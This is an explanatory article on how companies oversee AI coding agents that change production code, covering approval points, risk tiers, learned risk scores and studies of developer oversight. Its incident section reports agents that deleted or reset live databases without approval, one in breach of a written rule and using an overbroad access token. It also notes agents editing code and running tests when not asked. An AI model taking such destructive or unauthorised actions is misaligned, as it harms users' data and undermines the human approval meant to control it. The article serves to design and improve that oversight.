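# Graduated autonomy: how people oversee AI agents that write and change production code

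## How an agent's change reaches production, and where a person can step in

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands until a task is done. Companies now use coding agents to write and change production code, which is code that real users or live business systems depend on. The usual safeguard has long been for a second engineer to read each change before it goes live, but agents can write more code than engineers can read. Graduated autonomy is one answer to this problem. The human approval an agent needs depends on the risk of the work, the agent's record at that kind of work, or both, and an agent loses some of its freedom if its results worsen.

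The idea of handing over control by degrees is decades older than language models. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone. Its middle levels still describe most of the options for coding agents. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. A designer can therefore automate the gathering of information heavily and the choice of action hardly at all. The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation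 Systems* (2021), a standard first published in 2014, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* (Choi) explains that the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2, and that the system performs the complete driving task from Level 3 upwards. An SAE level describes a feature's design and does not change with the car's performance, whereas in graduated autonomy an agent's level can rise or fall with its record.

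### The growth in agent-written code

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per human-landed change at Meta rose 105.9% in a year, where "landed" means accepted into the shared code. Changes per developer per month rose 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the increase to agents. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer was producing roughly three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

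Anthropic (2026) reports that its main repository, which holds most of its code, averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and received over 30,000 a day as of September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of weekday merges, which began the year at roughly 1,000, had tripled by the end of May and passed 10,000 around the middle of August. They were near 17,000 at the start of September and peaked at 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic's September figure therefore looks more like a record day than an average, though the growth is steep either way. Merge counts also don't measure how large or useful each change was.

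Even so, reading 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours daily. Morris (2026) argues more generally in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that people who insist on inspecting every line become the bottleneck, because agents generate code faster than anyone can inspect it. At Anthropic, the strain has since spread to source control, builds and automated tests, which the company now names as its limiting factor.

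### From request to live users

Suppose an online shop's receipts show the wrong date when a customer buys something close to midnight. An engineer describes the fault to an agent and asks for a fix, and that request is the task. Other tasks are preset or created automatically. Engineers at Meta write "runbooks", which are preset prompts for recurring chores such as deleting code that no longer does anything, and one of the company's tools finds problems on code-quality dashboards and creates the tasks itself.

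The agent reads the code that prints receipts and writes a plan that lists the files it intends to change and how it will test the result. This is the first point at which a company can require approval. By reading a few paragraphs, a person can catch a misunderstood request before any code exists. But approving a plan is weak protection against what comes later, since an agent can depart from its plan halfway through.

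The agent next edits the code and runs commands. It should do both in a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files, commands and network addresses it can reach. The edits go into a separate copy of the code, so they cannot affect customers yet. Commands need more care because any that the sandbox allows take effect immediately. One command may run a harmless test, while another installs software, sends data over the network or alters a live database. The single action is therefore the second approval point. The agent stops until a person, or a separate model called a machine approver, allows or blocks that one command.

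Automated tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. For the receipts, a test might simulate a purchase at 23:59 and check the date. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team behind the coding agent Claude Code uses tests before involving a colleague. The agent runs the tests, the build (which assembles the code into a working program) and a linter (which scans for common errors and bad style). A second agent then reads the edits without the first agent's working history.

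The agent now opens a change, the formal proposal to alter the shared code. GitHub, the code-hosting site, calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The company's machines run a required set of tests, and a failure blocks the change. Reviewers leave comments. Another engineer may have altered the same lines in the meantime, which creates a conflict that somebody has to resolve. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, reports that an agent commonly does this follow-up work on the Claude Code team, so an author may come back to find the change already updated. Approval therefore has to apply to the final version, because a reviewer who approved before the agent's last repair approved different code.

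Wang lists two purposes of code review: finding faults before they ship and building the team's shared understanding of its code. Adams and colleagues add that programmers keep higher standards when they know peers will look at their work, and that reviewers suggest better designs. A machine approver can take over much of the fault-finding but does far less for the team's understanding, so a company that removes human reviewers loses some of that understanding even if no extra bugs get through.

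The third approval point is the merge, which accepts the change into the shared code. Most companies have traditionally placed their human check here, but Meta and the Claude Code team now let some low-risk changes through without one. Large teams often put approved changes in a merge queue, which runs the tests again on the newest shared code with the change applied, because two changes that pass separately can fail together.

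A company can release merged code in stages, first to a few people and then to a wider group if nothing goes wrong. The Claude Code team puts new work behind a flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, and Anthropic's employees use the new work before the public does. Meta uses canary deployments, in which a small part of the live system runs the new version before the rest does. Release is the fourth approval point, and a cautious company can ask for a new decision each time it widens the group.

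After release, engineers monitor the running system through logs and measurements such as error counts. If the new receipts are wrong in another way, the engineer on duty can turn off the flag, write another fix, or revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge.

### Approval beforehand, review afterwards, and monitoring

Each of the four approval points holds the work until someone decides. This is the strongest form of control, but it delays changes. Meta uses a looser version for some agent-written changes. Once the automated checks approve a change, it lands after a set delay unless a person rejects it first, so it can land without anyone having looked at it.

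Review can also happen after a change lands. Meta lets certain changes by human authors land at once, and a colleague reviews them later. The author doesn't have to wait, but a faulty change stays live until the reviewer gets to it. Deferred review is therefore reasonable only where the harm done in the meantime is small and the company can undo it.

Monitoring measures the effects of running code, so nobody has to read the code itself. It works well for faults that show up in a measurement, such as a crash or a sudden slowdown. A wrong date on one receipt in a thousand may go unnoticed until a customer complains, and a security hole that no attacker has found may produce no signal at all. For these faults, monitoring is a poor replacement for a check before the merge.

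Every check, human or automated, can fail in two ways. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions or faulty changes it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions or sound changes it blocks. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk-scoring model might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that would cause a production incident, which is a miss rate of 40%.

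The share of flagged changes that are false alarms depends on how common dangerous changes are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 changes would cause an incident, and that the model flags 1,000 changes, of which 6 are dangerous and 994 are harmless. It has flagged about 10% of the harmless changes, and its users must read about 166 of them for each dangerous change they find. It has also missed four dangerous changes. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those four but give people more to read. At 30,000 changes a day, even a 10% flag rate would send 3,000 to human readers.

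Adding checks reduces the share of defects that get through, but by less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two checks that each miss 40% of defects would together miss 16% if their failures were unrelated. When one language model writes the code and a similar one reviews it, the reviewer is likely to overlook some of the same defects the writer did, and the combined miss rate will be higher.

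### Reversible and irreversible actions

How much a miss matters depends on whether anyone can undo the result. An edit to the receipt code is easy to undo because programmers keep code under version control, a system that stores every earlier state. An engineer can revert a bad edit in minutes without knowing much about what was wrong with it. Reverting the code doesn't undo the edit's effects, though, so receipts already sent with the wrong date stay wrong.

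In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and deleted the database to "fix" it without asking for confirmation. It did so despite a written rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings.

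The hosting company, Railway, explained how the deletion happened in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task required. The agent used it to send a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the database immediately and offered no undo. A person deleting the same database through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway recovered the data from separate disaster copies it kept elsewhere. It has since added the same 48-hour window to the programming interface.

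So the same deletion was reversible by one route and irreversible by another, until Railway changed its software to make the second route reversible too. In a graduated scheme, making an action reversible can take less effort than finding someone to approve it every time, and it still works when the approver makes a mistake.

Approvers make mistakes, partly because dangerous commands can look harmless. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page records a case from July 2026 in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal project. Antipov (2026) gives the details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", whose name suggests that it only compares two versions of a database's structure. The command also needs a scratch database, which the Prisma tool wipes first, and the agent had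 supplied the address of the live one. The reset affected all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the contents. The developer had given the agent direct access to the live database and required no manual confirmation. A confirmation prompt might have helped, but only if the person answering it had checked the address as well as the command's name.

In both cases the damage happened while the agent was still working, before there was any change to merge or release, so requiring human approval only at the merge would not have prevented it.

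## Choosing between supervisory, collaborative and graduated arrangements

A company can use some or all of the four approval points, and can vary them by task. In a supervisory arrangement, the agent does the work and a person approves each consequential step or result. In a collaborative arrangement, a person and an agent plan and carry out the work together, and either can take the next step. Under graduated autonomy, the required approval depends on the task's risk or the agent's track record, and each level of approval is called a tier.

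The arrangements differ in who sets the plan, who approves the work and when, and what happens if nobody answers. Unanswered requests matter most at night and at weekends, when an agent can keep working while its approver is asleep.

| | Supervisory | Collaborative | Graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the plan? | The agent usually drafts it, and a person accepts or changes it | Both, and either can revise it during the work | The agent, within limits that people set in advance; strict tiers may require a person to accept the plan |
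| Who approves? | A person | The person working with the agent, by keeping, editing or rejecting its output | Depends on the tier: automated checks alone, a machine approver, or one or more people |
| At which point? | Before each consequential action, at the merge or before release | Throughout the work, with no fixed gate | Wherever the tier requires it |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The agent waits | The agent finishes its own part, then waits | Low-tier work goes ahead; high-tier work waits |

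### One task under each arrangement

Suppose the online shop with the wrong dates on its receipts decides to store each customer's time zone. An engineer asks an agent to add a time-zone column to the customer table and fill it in for the 400,000 existing customers. Adding an empty column doesn't change existing data, and the shop can remove the column later. Filling it, which programmers call a backfill, means writing to every customer's row. The backfill script has to guess each time zone from an address, and a wrong guess puts wrong dates on receipts. The first backfill is easy to undo because the column was empty. Once customers can correct their own time zones, a second backfill could overwrite their corrections.

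In a supervisory arrangement, the engineer reads the agent's plan and accepts it. The agent writes both scripts and tries them on a copy of the database. The engineer then separately approves merging the scripts, adding the column to the live database, and running the backfill. The engineer makes four decisions in all, and if they go home after the merge, the new column and the backfill wait until morning.

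In a collaborative arrangement, the engineer and agent start by looking at the data. The engineer knows that several thousand business customers registered under a head office in another country, a fact that isn't in the code. The engineer writes the rule for those customers, and the agent writes everything else. They inspect a few hundred filled rows, correct the rule and try again. They catch the head-office problem before the script touches live data. But the engineer helped write the change and may overlook its faults, so someone else still needs to review it.

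In a graduated arrangement, the agent submits the column and the backfill as separate changes. It edits and tests both in a sandbox without asking anyone. The shop has put adding an empty column in a low-risk tier, so that change goes live once it passes the automated checks. The backfill is in a high-risk tier because it writes to every customer's row, and a person must look at a sample of the results before it runs. If nobody responds, the backfill doesn't run, and the empty column does no harm. The engineer makes one decision instead of four, but only because somebody decided earlier that adding a column was low risk. On some databases, certain ways of adding a column lock a large table for minutes, and no person would be checking for that.

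### Two senses of "graduated"

"Graduated" can describe tiers of autonomy that a company sets by the risk of the work or tiers that an agent earns through its record. With risk tiers, a new agent and a proven one face the same requirement for the same work, and that requirement changes only when the company reclassifies the work. An earned tier applies to one agent doing one kind of task, and the agent can lose it.

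It makes sense to combine risk tiers with earned tiers, so that risk sets the most freedom an agent can have for a kind of work and the agent's record determines how much of that freedom it gets. Under risk tiers alone, an agent keeps the same freedom even when its results get worse. An agent governed only by earned tiers could be allowed to delete live databases unsupervised because its last hundred deletions went well.

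Writers often combine the risk and earned senses of graduated autonomy. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes six levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to a manager agent that runs others and calls on people for exceptions. An engineer may use several levels in a day. Osmani writes that risk and reversibility limit how much autonomy an agent should have, which is the risk sense, and that autonomy should rise only as evidence accumulates, which is the earned sense. He adds that a rewrite of payment code with strong tests and easy rollback can support more autonomy than a documentation task with no authoritative source to check against. A task's name is therefore a poor guide to its tier. Morris also combines the senses, suggesting that agents score their own proposed improvements for risk, cost and benefit, and that people automatically approve those with certain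 scores as confidence grows.

People already seem to respond to an agent's record without a formal scheme. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,262 performance problems that six coding agents tried to fix in 582 public repositories (projects' stores of code). The agent's track record in a repository, and the repository's record of merging other agents' changes, explained the outcome better than the other properties the study measured. Maintainers may have been trusting agents that had done well, but some may accept most of what agents send. A record of merges is also weaker evidence than a record of correct code.

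### Other names for these arrangements

None of the three names has a settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales that apply the same words to different parties. On a 2023 scale, "AI as a consultant" means that the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. On a 2025 scale, "user as a consultant" means that the agent leads and asks the person for advice, which is nearly the opposite.

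The 2025 scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It has five roles for the user:

- An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to take a consequential action.
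- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no other control.

The collaborative arrangement closely matches the collaborator role. The supervisory arrangement is closest to the approver role, though a supervisor who can change the plan is also partly a consultant. Graduated autonomy doesn't match any single role. In the shop, for example, the engineer is close to an observer for the empty column and an approver for the backfill.

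Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. A company can therefore install a better model without moving it to a tier with more autonomy.

Morris classifies people by their position relative to the agent's working loop. A person in the loop inspects what the agent produces. A person on the loop maintains the "harness" of specifications, checks and guidance that the agent works under. A person outside the loop describes the desired outcome and leaves the method to the agent. If the backfill assigns the wrong time zones, an engineer in the loop corrects the script, while an engineer on the loop adds a check to catch the same mistake in later backfills. Supervisory and collaborative arrangements both keep people in the loop. Designing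 the tiers of a graduated arrangement is work on the loop, although the strict tiers still need someone in the loop.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

The best evidence for close collaboration comes from a small study with an old model. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to before. The developers used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, in sessions of about an hour. Excluding four issues dropped for outside reasons, they solved 16 of 29. Those who handed over the whole issue succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 83% for those who gave the agent one step at a time. Developers solved 11 of the 14 issues on which they wrote some code themselves, and 5 of the 15 on which they wrote none.

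With so few issues, two or three different outcomes would change these percentages a good deal. The developers also chose their own methods, so the two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty. One participant reported handing over whole issues only when they were self-contained. If others did the same, the issues handed over whole were the easier ones, and working step by step helped more than the percentages suggest. Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably need less guidance of this kind, but even a better model lacks information that only the developer has. Developers solved 14 of 22 issues when they supplied such expert knowledge and 2 of 7 when they didn't.

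Working side by side also caused trouble. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for code changes. When one developer edited the code at the same time as the agent, the agent duplicated part of the fix. Another developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests without being asked, and the log disappeared.

These developers watched the agent live for 84% of their prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found almost the reverse when they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, in July and August 2025. They identified four forms of oversight:

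- control in advance, such as instructions and lists of forbidden actions
- planning together with the agent
- monitoring in real time
- review afterwards

The regular users Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents while the agents worked, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They split work into small tasks and checked the results. Kumar and colleagues' participants behaved differently, probably because most of them were new to such agents and had a researcher watching them.

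Review afterwards was often partial. Some interviewees treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the output, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the programming language themselves. An approval in a supervisory arrangement may therefore mean only that somebody liked the plan and saw that the tests passed. The interviewees also adjusted their effort to the stakes, so each developer was in effect setting risk tiers privately. One read and approved every line in serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

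Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working on tasks from their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised. The study revised an older model by Thomas Sheridan, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. The revised model has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Teaching now comes mostly after review, as feedback on work the agent has already done. "Update assets" means turning repeated corrections into lasting instructions, which Morris calls working on the loop. In Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues found developers coping with the load by putting more effort into planning, writing reusable instructions, and having other agents do some of the supervising.

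Planning has been a human task in these systems from early on. Atlassian built an agent called HULA that reads a work item in Jira, the company's issue tracker, then proposes a plan and writes the code, with an engineer refining its work at both stages. According to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, the company's 12,000 engineers had submitted more than 950,000 pull requests in a year, and it wanted to relieve them of repetitive tasks. Engineers thought that HULA reduced their effort on straightforward work, but code quality was sometimes a concern. *Human In The Loop Software Development Agents Challenges and Future Directions* (2025) reports two further difficulties at Atlassian. Running tests took a lot of computation, and language models were inconsistent judges of code. *Loop Engineering* (2026) also puts people and agents in the team's existing collaboration system, but it concentrates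 human effort at a few consequential gates.

The division of labour looks similar at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model classified the decisions from transcripts, so the figures are approximate.

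### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

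That is a plausible reading, but the study doesn't show that the later style is safer. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so some users may have taken time to find the automatic approval setting. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that many of these users were paying attention. In August 2026, after the study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that automatic approval would become the default on several plans, partly because users were approving 97% of prompts.

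In the February study, Anthropic also looked at tool calls, the single actions that agents take, by customers who build their own agents on its models. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complexity isn't the same as risk, and some human review may have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it. Still, because approving every step of a long task is tedious, people left to themselves seem to supervise less when there is more to check. A risk tier can correct for this only if somebody sets it before the work starts.

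Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to automate adjustments to an agent's autonomy in *Hedwig*. They surveyed 21 software engineers, of whom 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their coding agent, Hedwig, always enforces some rules, such as a ban on editing certain files. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including its size, its security sensitivity and the developer's earlier approvals and denials. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a one-line notice, or stops to ask. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after five approved edits, and more likely to ask about an important file after three denials. Developers can also withdraw one permission without resetting the others.

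In a test with 11 write operations and invented developer histories, Hedwig stopped to ask a cautious developer six times, including all four times that another language model, acting as judge, considered necessary. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, stopped at two of those four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test is too small to establish much. A more serious problem is that Hedwig learns to predict what the developer will approve, so a developer who approves nearly everything without reading it will teach the agent to stop asking. An earned tier requires a record of whether the work was right, which approvals alone don't provide.

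### A supervisor without software training

A supervisory arrangement doesn't always require someone who can read code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal software training who used coding agents to build and run a live platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and supported note-taking. The study drew on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records.

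The operator approved or revised each plan, and nothing reached the live platform without her explicit approval. She delegated nearly everything between those two points. An agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation reviewed the change. The operator then tried the change on staging, a private copy of the platform. The agents had no access to the live platform's data. She also decided which lessons went into the rulebook that the main coding agent read at the start of every session.

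This worked well for anything she could see on a screen. The clearest failures occurred in parts she could observe only through other software. Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nobody received an error. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so it left out missing checks. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

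The operator learned to test her checks by recreating a known fault and confirming that the right check failed. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside security references, the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is respectable coverage for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure, and a single case can't show how often such an arrangement works. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to missing the same faults.

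Anthropic's June study gives some reason to think that she isn't a rare exception. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a success confirmed by the transcript 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. Knowledge of the problem mattered more. Across all kinds of session, novices at the task reached confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. But success within a session doesn't show whether a backup will work six months later.

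### Is graduated autonomy a separate arrangement?

To some extent, graduated autonomy is just a rule for moving between supervision and collaboration. At any moment a person is approving the agent's work, sharing it or leaving it alone, and no tier changes what those activities are like. If people approve prompts without reading them in a supervisory arrangement, they will do the same in a strict tier.

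A graduated scheme can have tiers in which no person approves changes, as in Meta's delayed landing. The other two arrangements always keep a person involved, so a graduated scheme can be more than a rule for moving between them. A dangerous change that ends up in one of these tiers may reach customers without anyone seeing it. Full supervision avoids this kind of failure because a person sees every change, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones are dangerous.

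Most of the effort in a graduated arrangement goes into deciding how much review each task needs. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, criticises the usual human-in-the-loop approach for assuming fairly fixed roles, when teams need to reassign work as its risk and the system's capability change. To do this, a company has to classify its work, keep a record for each kind of task and notice when results decline. Skipping review without taking these steps isn't graduated autonomy. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2026 finding that most pull requests by agents receive no human review, and it's unlikely that somebody assessed the risk of each one first.

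### When each arrangement fits

Supervision best suits work that is rare, new to the agent or harmful if done wrong. A company can start it on the first day because it needs no risk classes or track record. It also makes someone answerable for every decision. It works less well at high volume, because the more often people have to approve changes, the less attention they give each one.

Collaboration is better when the request is still vague, or when the person knows things that the agent can't find out. It can also help people keep their skills and their understanding of the code. Feng and colleagues recommend it for tasks that people benefit from doing themselves, and 12 of the 21 engineers in Shukla and colleagues' survey worried about losing their understanding of the code they work on. Collaboration needs a person's attention for as long as the work lasts, so it is poorly suited to large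 numbers of routine changes.

Graduated autonomy is worthwhile where a company has many similar changes, good tests and a quick way to revert. A team that updates thousands of software components a year can sort the updates by risk and soon learn how well an agent handles them. A team that runs eight backfills a year can still use risk tiers, but it will wait years for a track record it can rely on and should keep approving each backfill.

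A company can use all three arrangements on one task. The shop's engineer could work out the time-zone rules with the agent, let the empty column go live after automated checks, and have a colleague approve the backfill.

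## Sorting work by what could go wrong

Someone at the shop had to classify the empty column as low risk. A company with thousands of changes a day can't have someone judge each one. It can write rules that assign a tier based on known facts about a task, such as which system it touches and what data the system holds. Or it can train a model on past changes and the incidents they caused, then use the model's score to assign the tier. Rules mostly reflect how much harm a mistake would do, while scores estimate how likely a mistake is.

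### Written rules

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sets out an unusually explicit set of rules, the Oversight Classification Model. It is meant for banks and other regulated businesses. One of its starting points is a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human involvement when AI is used for "strategic" functions, such as approving loans or transfers. The model describes each coding task along four dimensions:

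- **Regulatory impact** is strategic if the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, and non-strategic otherwise.
- **Customer proximity** is direct, indirect or internal.
- **Reversibility** is full, partial or irreversible, depending on whether the company can roll the code back without harming customers.
- **Data sensitivity** is personal, business or public.

In tier 1, the strictest of the three, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and approves the release afterwards. In tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. In tier 3, nobody approves anything, and the company monitors the result.

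The algorithm draws on a registry, which lists the strategic functions, and a dependency graph, which maps the parts of the code that rely on one another. It also calculates how confident it is in the four values. It then works through these rules and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the task is strategic, it gets tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, it gets tier 2.
3. If it affects customers indirectly and involves personal data, it gets tier 2.
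4. If it affects customers indirectly and is irreversible, it gets tier 2.
5. If confidence is below a set threshold, it gets tier 1.
6. If the dependency graph links it to a strategic function, it gets tier 1 when the link is one step long and tier 2 when it is longer.
7. Anything else gets tier 3.

Kang applies the rules to a fictional bank. Changing the threshold for approving credit is strategic, so it goes straight to tier 1. Updating the transfer screen in the mobile app is non-strategic and fully reversible, but customers use the screen, so it gets tier 2. Adding a field to an internal log gets tier 3. The transfer screen example shows how much these results depend on the registry. Approving transfers is a strategic function under the Thai policy, and somebody had to decide that the screen for requesting a transfer is not strategic.

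### An error in the order of the rules

Kang makes two claims about the model, and neither holds under the published order. The first is that the model is monotonic, meaning that raising any risk dimension never leads to lighter oversight. The second is that it is fail-safe, meaning that a task never gets a lighter tier than its true risk calls for, as long as its values are correct or the algorithm has detected that they are uncertain.

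Suppose an agent has to change the function that rounds currency amounts, and the algorithm has low confidence in its classification of the task. If only internal systems use the function, the task reaches rule 5 and gets tier 1. If the function also produces the balance that customers see in the app, rule 2 returns tier 2 before rule 5 can run. The model isn't monotonic, because the task gets lighter oversight when it moves closer to customers. It isn't fail-safe either. If the function also helps to decide loans and the registry doesn't show this, the task belongs in tier 1, and the low confidence should have put it there.

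Rule 6 has the same problem even when confidence is high. An internal task one step away from credit approval gets tier 1, but a customer-facing task one step away gets tier 2.

In 56 of the 324 possible combinations of inputs, the algorithm returns tier 2 although a later rule would have required tier 1. The total comes from multiplying the 54 combinations of values for the four dimensions by two levels of confidence (high or low) and three possibilities for the link to a strategic function (absent, one step long or longer). Kang has no data from a working deployment, so it is unknown how often real tasks would fall into those 56.

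The algorithm can also assign risky internal work to tier 3, which Kang reserves for tasks on which every dimension indicates low impact. Suppose an agent writes a script that permanently deletes old internal records. The task is non-strategic and internal, confidence is high, and the dependency graph shows no link to a strategic function. Irreversibility counts under Rule 4 only when customers are indirectly affected, so the script is assigned to tier 3. A change to the code that handles the bank's own payroll data could end up there in the same way.

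Evaluating every rule and taking the strictest result fixes the ordering error. Tier 1 is the strictest, so a task gets the lowest tier number that any matching rule returns, or tier 3 if no rule matches. The uncertain, customer-facing task now matches rules 2 and 5 and gets tier 1. The model is also monotonic as long as confidence and dependencies stay the same, because raising any other dimension never removes a match without adding one that is at least as strict.

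Taking the strictest result doesn't help with the deletion script, since no rule matches it. The bank needs a rule that puts every irreversible task in tier 2 or stricter, and probably another for personal data.

| Task (all non-strategic) | Published order | Strictest result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, low confidence | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Customer-facing, low confidence | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Internal, one step from credit approval | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
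| Customer-facing, one step from credit approval | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Internal, irreversible, high confidence, no link | Tier 3 | Tier 3, or tier 2 with the extra rule |

The repaired version sends more work to people, and could send much more if confidence is often low. Kang recommends first running the classifier in "shadow mode", in which it assigns tiers without enforcing them, and comparing its results with human judgement. A bank can use that period to set the confidence threshold.

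OpenAI's coding agent Codex already applies the strictest result to single commands. *Rules*, a page in its documentation, explains that a rule can allow a command, ask the user or forbid it. If several rules match, forbidding overrides asking, and asking overrides allowing. Codex also splits simple combined commands before it applies the rules. Permission to run "git add", which marks files for saving, therefore doesn't cover a line that runs "git add" and then deletes every file on the machine. A rules file can include example commands, which Codex checks when it loads the file. A similar test would have exposed the bank's ordering error by requiring each customer-facing task to get at least as strict a tier as its internal counterpart.

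Other tools still depend on the order of their rules. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a review tool that matches each file against a list of patterns and uses the first match. GitHub's list of required reviewers uses the last match. Either can work if whoever writes the list is careful, but a new line can override an older, stricter one without anyone noticing.

### Learned scores

Meta moved from rules to scores because of code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when it blocked most changes to avoid incidents. It first replaced complete freezes with lists of risky folders. Experts in each area drew up the lists, and engineers needed a reason, and sometimes approval, to change anything in those folders. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, tested the lists against past incidents.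 The lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the incidents. Holding back the same number of changes at random would have caught about 27.3% of the incidents, so the lists were only modestly better than chance.

With the same number of changes held back, a model that scored each file would have caught 56% of incidents, and one that scored each whole change would have caught 60.8%. Most files in a risky folder may be harmless, and an edit to a comment is harmless in any file. The comparison predates the spread of coding agents, and Meta's lists may have been worse than a careful company's would be. It still gives reason for caution about setting tiers by asking senior engineers which folders worry them.

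Meta's current model is the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The older is a logistic regression, a formula that weights about a dozen facts, including the size of the change, earlier incidents in the same files and the author's experience with them. The newer is a language model that Meta trained further on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. The model takes a change's title, test plan and code as input, and the score is the probability it assigns to the label 1.

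Abreu and colleagues tested the regression and the language model on about 181,000 changes from mid-2023, with 305 incidents. The 10% of changes that the regression rated riskiest included 27.9% of those that caused incidents. For the language model, the share was 42.3%, but it was only 22.6% without the extra training on incidents. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) still puts the trained model's share at just over 40%.

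Meta uses percentile thresholds to turn risk scores into tiers. At P5, only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores qualify for lighter review, and at P50, the lowest-scoring half qualify. According to Adams and colleagues, the default is P5 for changes by people and P20 for most AI-written changes. Approved runbooks with good safety records get P50. The score is one of several checks a change must pass before it can land without a person reviewing it.

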